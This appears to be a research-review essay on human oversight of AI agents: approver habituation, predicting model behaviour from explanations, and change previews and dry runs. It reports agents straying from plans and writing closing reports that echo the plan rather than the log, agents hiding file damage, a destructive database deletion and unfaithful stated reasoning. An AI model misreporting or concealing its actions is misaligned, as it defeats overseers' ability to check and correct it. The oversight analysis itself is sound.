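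Supervising an agent can also narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight tasks themselves on mock shopping, social media and video sites, and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing another eight. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into something they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The study counted letting the recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

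Overall, people avoided the traps more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They did better in ten of the 16 tasks, equally well in four and worse in two. The paper's text gives the number of improved tasks as 14, which doesn't match its figures. When the trap was a pre-selected setting, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But people often avoided a trap without spotting it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One participant said of the agent's choice of product, "I did not even see other ones."

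Unlike Anthropic's testers, people in this study almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order. The most obvious difference is that the agent in this study rarely asked, so people had little chance to get used to the requests.

### Why people stop checking

Psychologists and security researchers had described most of the likely causes long before AI agents existed: habituation, the rarity of harm, deference to automation, workload and incentives. Most of the studies of agents were not designed to separate these causes, and several probably operate at once.

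Habituation means people respond less to something the more often they see it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that. The decline among Anthropic's testers looks much the same, as does the behaviour of one developer in Salerno and colleagues' interviews, who clicks through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

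Requiring people to predict an action's effects would probably reduce habituation at first, because writing down an expected effect takes more thought than pressing a button. But after many requests, people might type "deletes temporary files, nothing else" as automatically as they once clicked the button. To prevent this, the requirement would have to apply to few enough actions that nobody developed a stock answer.

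The rarity of harmful actions would make them easier to miss, even for a reviewer who never got bored. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

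Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect with agents. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success may therefore be enough to cancel the effect of seeing a failure, though the second figure comes from only six people and may not hold up.

A forecast requirement could give approvers more feedback, though it can't make harmful requests more common. Approvers who predict effects can be right or wrong about every request, including the harmless ones, whereas those who watch only for danger may go months without learning whether they would recognise it. The online shop's approver, for example, would learn from a dry run that they had misunderstood the database. Approvers get this feedback only if someone compares their forecasts with what happened.

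Deference to automation means accepting a machine's judgement in place of one's own. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These people missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants who accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed logical deferred in much the same way.

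Requiring approvers to predict an action's effects could counter this deference if they had to do so before seeing the agent's explanation. The order may matter as much as the requirement, because many people who saw the explanation first would copy it, and their predictions would add no new information.

Requiring forecasts would add to a workload that is already a problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people monitor an automated system during a flight simulation. They detected the system's failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but could become much worse at it when they also had to steer and manage fuel, especially if the system's reliability stayed constant. Developers who approve agent actions are nearly always doing something else as well. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained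 that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a faster tool. Wu and colleagues found that most developers reported a lighter workload with agents, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

If each forecast took 30 seconds, forecasts for 50 prompts would add 25 minutes. Many people would avoid that by writing broad permission rules or switching the prompts off, as users already do from the start in a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions. Requiring a forecast for every prompt could therefore leave an organisation with fewer human checks than before. Limiting the requirement to a handful of serious actions avoids most of the extra time, but somebody has to identify those actions in advance.

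Incentives also favour approval. Refusing a request delays the approver's own work at once, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Judges who review search warrants are in a somewhat similar position, because they normally hear only from the police. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed more than 33,000 reviews in Utah's electronic warrant system. Judges approved about 98% of the warrants. The median review took three minutes, and one warrant in ten was approved within a minute of being opened.

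The approval rate for warrants, like the one for Claude Code, is weak evidence that people approve without checking, since the police may mostly submit sound applications. The review times are stronger evidence, although some applications may be simple enough to judge in three minutes. Neither figure separates the effect of incentives from that of workload or habit.

Requiring a forecast does little by itself to motivate approvers to be accurate. A developer who wants the agent to continue can write whatever forecast will get the action through. Scoring forecasts and withdrawing approval rights from people who score badly would give approvers a personal reason to be accurate. It would also give them a reason to write forecasts too vague to be wrong, unless they had to predict something specific, such as which tables will change and by how many rows.

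## How well can people predict what an AI model will do?

People are mediocre at predicting what a language model will do. In the one recent experiment that tested this directly, reading the model's own explanation made people much more confident but barely more accurate. Other AI models often benefit more from such explanations, so testing them can't replace testing people. Some developers rely on the plan an agent writes, but coding agents skip about a quarter of the steps they plan.

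All of this concerns predicting an agent's behaviour, not the effects of its actions. Someone approving a single action can already see what the agent wants to do. Approvers need to predict behaviour only when they approve a whole plan, choose "always allow", or refuse a request, since the agent may then look for another way.

### How researchers test predictions

A simulatability experiment usually has four steps:

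1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer reads the question and the answer, and in some conditions also the explanation.
3. The observer predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question (a "counterfactual").
4. The researchers put the changed question to the model and compare its answer with the prediction.

Observers have to predict the model's answer even if they think it is wrong. The benefit of the explanation is their accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Without that comparison, a high score could just mean the questions were easy.

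An explanation can do well on this test even if it describes bad behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves, describes a hypothetical model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor safety rule, but anyone who knew it could predict that the model would refuse a harmless question about bath bombs and answer a dangerous one that avoided the word.

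Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to explanations in ordinary language and defined two measures:

- Precision = correct predictions ÷ changed questions that the explanation lets the observer answer
- Generality = 1 − the average similarity between two such questions

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can. An observer would predict that the model will also answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers "no", the explanation is less precise. It is still quite general, because it leads to predictions about many different birds. An explanation that mentioned only eagles would be less general, but might be more precise.

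An approver would want an agent's explanation to cover many future requests and to predict accurately what the agent will do. If an agent explains that it deletes only records nobody has used for a year, that covers many requests, but it helps only if the agent behaves that way. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely an explanation applied and how accurate it was.

### Expectations from past answers

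Users often see a model handle one task and, without any explanation, decide what else to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this kind of generalisation, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and reasoning. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

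Generalising from what a model has done to what else it can do works poorly when its abilities don't go together the way a person's do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the easier single-variable kind. A user who saw the second model solve multivariable problems would probably trust it with single-variable problems too. The second model could then make more mistakes in use than the first, even though it can answer everything the first one can.

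To look for this effect in real models, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when survey participants would change their minds. They then used it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared those expectations with the models' actual answers. They scored each expectation as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the estimated probability that people give to a correct answer, and y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers count. An α of 1 fits a user who relies on the model whenever they think it is at least 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 fits one who needs to be 99% sure.

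On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a far smaller model, had the best (0.392). Almost all the weight at the 99% threshold falls on questions the model got wrong, so the scores imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions, and GPT-4 a slightly higher chance than Alpaca.

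Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and no participant chose a task for a model. The study is better evidence that people misjudge what models can do. In one example, participants who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model then got the arithmetic wrong.

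A more recent experiment suggests that people make such errors partly because they expect an AI to choose much as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make economic choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a user, and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices.

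He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's actual choice − average human choice)

A perfect forecaster would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. As an invented example, suppose the average person would put $50 of $100 into a risky investment, the AI would put in $80, and a cautious participant would put in $30. If that participant's ρ is 0.5 and their r is 0.2, they expect the AI to invest (0.5 × $30) + (0.5 × $50) + 0.2 × ($80 − $50) = $46. They have noticed only a fifth of the difference between the AI and the average person, and their own caution has lowered the estimate further.

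Participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict the AI's choices more accurately. People were substantially better at predicting other people than at predicting the AI, even though they projected their own preferences onto both about as strongly. He et al. expect people to project their preferences onto models after GPT-4o too, because the projection did not depend on what the AI chose.

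The online shop's approver could easily make this mistake. If they would never touch the backups themselves, they may assume the agent won't either and choose "always allow" for deletions. In a theoretical model by He and colleagues, people who project their preferences onto an AI can hand over too many decisions. In the model, a better-aligned AI can even leave such people worse off, because they respond by delegating decisions they should have kept.

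### Do explanations help people predict?

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam to infer GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions from the models' explanations. The workers' inferences matched the models' answers 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and the type of explanation. These figures include only the questions for which workers thought the explanation settled the model's answer, about 59% of the total. The study had no group without explanations, so workers might have inferred some of the answers correctly without them.

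A sensible, factually correct explanation can still lead people to predict a model's answers wrongly. GPT-4 answered that it was difficult to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it answered that it wasn't. Across the study, how plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). An approver therefore can't rely on how reasonable an explanation sounds to judge whether it predicts the model's behaviour.

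In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The evidence that the explanations help people is weak, although Hong and Roth describe them as consistently helpful to both people and models. The gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance or to a second look at the question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the follow-up question only added background facts, and from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing, when it reversed an assumption in the original question. Many volunteers seem to have expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer.

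The volunteers' notes show that they predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the new answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

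The jump in confidence is a problem for any gate that blocks actions when the approver's stated confidence is too low. An explanation from the agent could raise many hesitant approvers' confidence above the threshold while leaving their forecasts about as accurate as before. This is another reason to collect the forecast before showing the explanation.

### What changes when the predictor is a model

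Testing people is slow and expensive, so most recent studies use AI models as judges instead. The results look better. In the same 2026 study, Hong and Roth found that explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker of two model judges and by about 15 for the stronger. Part of this gain may come from judges attempting more questions when given explanations, because they were allowed to say that they could not infer an answer.

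On questions with two possible answers, the model judge agreed with the human volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but those annotators only had to judge whether an explanation logically implied an answer. A model judge seems to be a poor substitute for people when the task is to guess what a model will do.

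The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. The two questions in each pair differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted the answers, with and without the explanation.

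When predictors already do well without an explanation, they have little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, errors fall from 30% to 20%, so the normalised gain is 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5% and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

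Much of that help did not depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. So the predictors benefited mostly from having a plausible account of the problem, and only a little from that account coming from the model itself. An approver might get much of the same benefit from an account written by a colleague or a second model.

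Hong and Roth's second 2026 paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, has a similar result. GPT-5 mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about a passage of text. Its share of exact matches rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when it read the step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before answering, but by only 3 to 4.5 points when it read an explanation written afterward. But one model's reasoning also helped it predict the others. Reasoning from Llama 3 added 24 points for Llama 3 itself and an average of 18 for the other models.

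Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's explanation misled every predictor in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

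Even an ideal observer could not predict all of a model's behaviour, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for another. A fair test of approvers would have to allow for this, or it would penalise them for the model's inconsistency. The models in these tests also had no clear reason to disguise how they decided. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that it is not known whether the explanations would be as useful if a model were trying to hide something.

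The results are worse for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for such behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its causes. Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

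A model's visible reasoning did not always reveal what caused its choice. One model, asked to choose from a list of television shows, picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether explanations helped five other models predict which edits would change a behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help. The researchers also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the findings of the earlier investigations. These trained explanations were specific and confident, but often wrong. They helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The strongest predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so wrong explanations could reduce their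 accuracy more.

These results may differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. A judgement about a patient with eight listed features has few possible reasons, so an explanation can name the right one, whereas a long conversation leaves many possible reasons. An agent's work session is more like the long conversation. The study did not test whether people respond to explanations as these models did. If they do, a confident but wrong explanation would do the most harm to an expert approver who would otherwise have predicted well.

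### Plans as forecasts of what an agent will do

An agent's plan is the closest thing most users have to a forecast of its behaviour. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Several worked hard on a plan with the agent before it started, so that they would have less to check and fix later.

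Five of the 17 treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work. They used it after the run instead of reading all the code, so they weren't strictly making forecasts. But they assumed that the agent follows its plan, and approving a plan in advance depends on the same assumption. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between.

The developers also knew that agents can stray from their instructions. One said that an agent sometimes follows them and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". Another noticed that agents start doing things nobody asked for after half an hour or an hour. Some treated an unusually long run as a warning sign. One said they knew which things the agent nearly always gets right and which it gets wrong. Some wrote lists of forbidden actions, based on failures they had seen or could imagine.

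Some of these informal forecasts may be good, but we can't tell how good from the interviews, because they contain no record of what the developers predicted and what then happened. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, so they had few chances to see a plan fail. The sample is also skewed towards experienced users at well-resourced companies. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and all the interviews took place in July and August 2025.

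Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how often coding agents keep to their plans. They used 2,646 recorded sessions in which the agent had stated a plan and the software had logged its actions. They sorted every planned step and every action into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

divergence = 1 − (longest run of planned steps that appear in the log in the same order ÷ number of planned steps)

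Planned steps count as matched if they appear in the log in the same order, even with other steps between them. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but the log shows two reads, an edit and another read. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is about 0.33. Divergence averaged 0.357 across the sessions. On average, agents skipped 27.7% of their planned steps.

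The true figure could be higher or lower. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited a different one would count as having kept to its plan, because both are edits. But a language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' text, and in a hand check of 171 steps, 33 were not in the text. Some of the "abandoned" steps may therefore never have been part of a plan.

Abandoning a planned step can be reasonable, because agents often learn something partway through that makes the step pointless. Sessions that diverged further from the plan were no more likely to end with the developer changing or removing the agent's code. So a developer who predicts the agent's actions from its plan will often be wrong about the steps, but the work may still be acceptable.

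Plans are also much shorter than the work they describe. The median plan had six steps, while the median session had 59 actions. Much of this gap is harmless, since one step can take many actions, but a person who approves a plan has not seen most of the commands. At the online shop, a plan might include the step "clean up inactive accounts" without mentioning that this would delete 8,400 order records. Of nearly 356,000 actions in the full set of sessions, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. The most useful figure for an approval gate would be how often the plan indicates that such a command is coming.

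Developers may not learn from their mistakes either, if they rely on the agent's closing report. These reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions the agents had taken. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it had strayed, the more its report resembled the original plan rather than the log. A developer who predicted from the plan and then checked the report could easily conclude that a wrong prediction had been right. To find out how well they predict an agent, approvers need to compare their forecasts with the log.

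Neither study asked people to predict an agent's next action, or where it would fail, and then scored their answers. Recorded sessions like these would make such an experiment fairly simple. Researchers could show developers a request and the agent's first 20 actions, give half of the developers the plan as well, and ask what the agent will do next and whether it will go beyond the request. They could then score the answers against the log and compare the two groups to see how much a plan helps people predict.

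## How well can people tell what a proposed action will change?

People often can't tell what an agent's action will change, mostly because the request leaves out facts they would need. When they are shown those facts, they approve far fewer harmful requests, but they still approve about a quarter to a third. Nobody appears to have directly tested how well approvers forecast effects on their own, so most of the evidence comes from what people approve and how agents have caused damage.

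### What a command leaves out

A routine command such as "python3 setup.py" can run code that the approval prompt doesn't show, and some of that code may come from strangers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a project that relies on a malicious component. When the agent runs "cargo build", the usual command for compiling software written in Rust, the component's build script can read the user's private login key and change their settings.

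Watching for dangerous words doesn't help much. Someone who looks for "rm", the usual command for deleting files, would miss the same deletion done with "unlink" or a line of Python.

In the same paper's 290 reports of file damage, automatic approval was a more common problem than uninformative prompts. Requiring a forecast would not have helped users who approved everything automatically, unless it also stopped them from switching the prompts off.

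In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, some or all of the data was permanently lost, and in another 29% the damage took substantial effort to repair. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, so the user could not count on it to point out the damage. People mostly report bad outcomes, so these figures describe how damage happens but not how often.

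Tool descriptions give approvers some help, because people can identify the general kind of effect from them fairly consistently. For a study of permission rules, Yan had three people label 120 tools by the kind of effect each could have, such as deleting something or spending money. They saw only each tool's name, description and input format, and their agreement was about 0.88 on scales where 1 is perfect. But the labels cover everything a tool can do, so "deletes records" would apply equally to removing one test account and removing 1,200 real ones. The labellers also did not run the tools to check whether the descriptions were true.

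### The same command in a different setting

Even someone who knows a program well needs to know the state of the system it will run on to predict what it will change. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving coding agents' commands, points out that the same command can have different effects in different workspaces, and that an approver who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart.

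Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, express this limit formally. Let H be everything that has happened in the agent's task so far, and π(H) the part of it that a given check can see. Suppose a harmful history H and a harmless history H′ look the same:

π(H) = π(H′)

No check based only on the approval prompt can reliably separate harmful actions from harmless ones when both produce the same prompt. If ten workspaces produce the same one-line prompt and the command does harm in only one of them, an approver who has only the prompt must either approve the harmful action or refuse nine harmless ones. Training would not change that, because the approver needs more information, either from the screen or from their own knowledge of the system.

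In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases and records what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates. The long list of new resources puzzled Grigorev, who stopped the agent and told it to remove the duplicates.

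While the agent worked on this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", arguing that Terraform should remove what it had created. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the command run. But the agent had unpacked the old folder and replaced the current state file with an earlier one, which listed a live online course platform. The command deleted the platform, a database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later.

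Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake had only created duplicates, though, and the same destroy command would have removed only those if the state file had not changed. Grigorev understood the command and was watching the agent, but he was wrong about the state file.

Grigorev also caught the first problem by noticing that a list of changes did not match what they expected. This informal forecast worked because Grigorev had a list to compare it with.

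Other people and programs keep changing the setting too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the relevant state of a computer may be hidden, delayed or already out of date when an agent acts. At the online shop, a customer could place an order on an "inactive" account between the approval and the deletion, and another program might then copy the deletion into the accounting system. Even an approver who knew the database perfectly could fail to predict both events.

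### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which an approver can see in the request itself, from cumulative ones, which an approver can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier steps. The auditor's report.csv was a cumulative violation, because the final request didn't show that the file contained raw invoice rows.

Chen, Dong and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. An agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key. It summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a message to the engineers on duty. Each step is reasonable, but the message may pass on the key. Searching the message for the key itself may not reveal this, because the agent could have paraphrased or re-encoded it.

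One study used 45 tasks in which the risk came from a combination of steps. Software checks modelled on existing defences stopped the harmful effect in 14 of them and detected it in five more only after it had happened. The tasks were designed to expose this weakness, so the checks would probably fail less often in ordinary work.

Some cumulative effects change what a result means without damaging anything. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records before an analysis. Dropping them can be sensible, but it changes which population the conclusions describe. Someone asked to approve publishing the final chart would have to know that the agent had dropped those records much earlier.

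### What changes when approvers see the facts

The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides the best evidence on how much information helps. Its 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, with 20 people using each of four screens. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the exact text of the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The last screen contained the same facts as the third, but arranged them around the action's consequence, which was stated in a sentence or two above the buttons. In the auditor example, the screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. This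 was not labeled a violation, so people still had to compare it with the instructions.

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
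| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Supplying facts accounted for 22.5 of those points. Stating the consequence accounted for the other 8.3, which may be due to chance, because the interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. The gain in comprehension from stating the consequence is uncertain for the same reason. The evidence that people decided faster than with the log is a little stronger, because the interval for the time saved, 0.1 to 11 seconds, just excludes zero.

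Some of the facts that helped were about the user's instructions rather than the action's effects. The first two screens didn't show those instructions, so someone could have predicted exactly which file would reach the auditor without seeing that this was forbidden. The full log and the instructions were added at the same step, so we can't tell how much of the 10.8-point drop at that step came from understanding the action better and how much from having the instructions to judge it against.

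People also approved fewer harmless requests as the screens showed more information. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people being more willing to refuse, rather than from better judgement. A measure of discrimination, which is how well people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, can separate the two.

Stating the consequence made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests when shown the log and 7 of 30 when shown the consequence statement. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to convey an effect that passes through several files.

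Participants in this experiment read a description of the action's consequence rather than predicting it themselves. The results therefore apply only to the lightest form of a forecast requirement, in which the screen states what the action would do. They don't show whether approvers could have written that statement themselves, or whether writing it would have improved their decisions.

The people with the full log came closest to forecasting, because they had to work out the consequence from a complete record. They still approved about a third of the forbidden requests. But nobody asked them to write down what they expected, so those who approved may have misread the log, skipped it, or understood it and had no objection.

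The experiment also gave people correct statements, which real software would not always do. In a separate test with 120 forbidden actions, the software behind the screen flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When its records had gaps, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

### Finding out by trying it first

Software can often observe an effect that a person would have to guess. An explanation of a command, by contrast, is still a prediction. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user can press a key at some prompts to get an explanation of the command and its risks without running it. A hidden script or a swapped state file could make that explanation wrong.

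A change preview compares the current state of a system with the state someone wants. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the company's documentation for Terraform, describes how this works:

1. Terraform reads the current state of the servers, databases and other resources it manages.
2. It compares them with the written configuration.
3. It lists what it would create, change or delete, without doing any of it.

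HashiCorp suggests checking that Terraform's list of proposed changes matches what you expected, which is possible only if you had an expectation beforehand. A preview of "terraform destroy" would almost certainly have listed Grigorev's live database. Grigorev now reviews every plan by hand and runs the commands personally.

A preview can go out of date. HashiCorp warns that if someone else changes the system after a plan is made, the effect may differ from the plan, so users should check again just before applying it. Previews also contain errors. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes plans that list changes which never happen. A single false entry is harmless, but a reviewer who often sees them may start to skim.

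Amazon's equivalent, the change set, shows which resources an update would add, modify or delete, with their properties before and after. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* says the update can still fail because of conditions that arise only while it runs. If one resource refers to another that the update might replace, the software can't determine beforehand whether the reference will change, according to AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*.

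A dry run sends the real request to the real system with an instruction not to save the result. Kubernetes (2019), a project that makes software for running programs across many machines, describes a dry run that fills in missing settings, applies the usual checks and returns the finished result. This can expose a mistake that isn't visible in the request, such as a default value nobody intended.

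But a dry run doesn't show what would happen after the change is stored. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, the documentation for a Kubernetes add-on, says that a dry run starts no programs and contacts no outside services. An approver learns that the request is valid and what it would store, but not whether the new program will work.

Staged execution runs a command in full but keeps its results in a holding area. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files, lists everything the agent created, altered, renamed or deleted, and lets the user keep or discard the changes. The paper tests it on 11 commands that looked routine but did hidden damage. Without the filesystem, Claude Code failed on ten of them. When given a summary of the changed files after each command, the agent noticed and undid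 the damage in eight.

In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The changes were not final, so the user could still have rejected them. But no people reviewed the changes in this test, and a person might well have made the same mistake, since an approver can know exactly what changed without knowing whether it should have.

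A full record can also overwhelm people. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs each command once in a copy of the workspace and logs the command's requests to the operating system. A single command can produce tens of kilobytes of log, most of it irrelevant. Another program has to condense the log before a person can use it, so the approver depends on the summary.

Outgoing actions need different treatment because a copy of the workspace doesn't include the customers or colleagues they would reach. Chen, Dong and colleagues built Cordon, a system that makes file changes in a copy and holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. When the task is ready, the software checks the whole sequence of actions, then releases or cancels the outbox. This would let a reviewer see, before anyone receives a message, that it draws on a log containing a secret key. After release, the software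 can only record what went out and help people limit the damage.

Rehearsing a command can change its result. Cordon blocks network access by default while a command runs in the copy, so a script that downloads its instructions from the internet might fail there and do something different later. If the rehearsal allows network access, the script can leak data during the test.

The most useful preview of a message is its text and list of recipients. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. A draft would have shown them what the agent was about to send, though not how the recipient would react.

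### Effects that nobody could foresee

A dry run would have counted the shop's linked orders, so a fair rule could hold the approver responsible for foreseeing them. It could not reasonably require the approver to predict which customers will want refunds next month, how a journalist will read an announcement, or what an outside supplier's system will do with a request. More skill or a better screen might narrow the possibilities, but no approver could state the outcome with any confidence.

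For such effects, the rule could ask for a range. The shop's approver might write that the deletion will remove between 1,200 and 10,000 rows, all from the accounts and orders tables. Software can then cancel the action if it would remove more than 10,000. Cordon already does something similar when a cleanup command would delete more files than its policy allows. The organisation would have to limit how wide a range could be, or approvers would soon learn to write ranges so wide that almost any result would fall within them.

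An approver can often describe the worst case even when estimating a range of outcomes would be a guess. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends asking which files, accounts or machines a command touches, whether it uses a broad wildcard (a pattern that can match many files), whether it is reversible, and whether it could expose a password or key. It also suggests checking whether a read-only command would give the same information. An approver can answer these questions without knowing the outcome, because they concern how far the damage could spread.

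The rule should also require approvers to say how the organisation would undo the action, and whether anyone has tried doing so. Grigorev had assumed that the automatic backups would survive if the database was deleted, but the same command deleted both. He now keeps separate backups, and every night a program restores one and runs a simple query to check that the data is usable. An approver at the shop could give the date of the last successful restore, which is much easier to verify than a prediction about customers.

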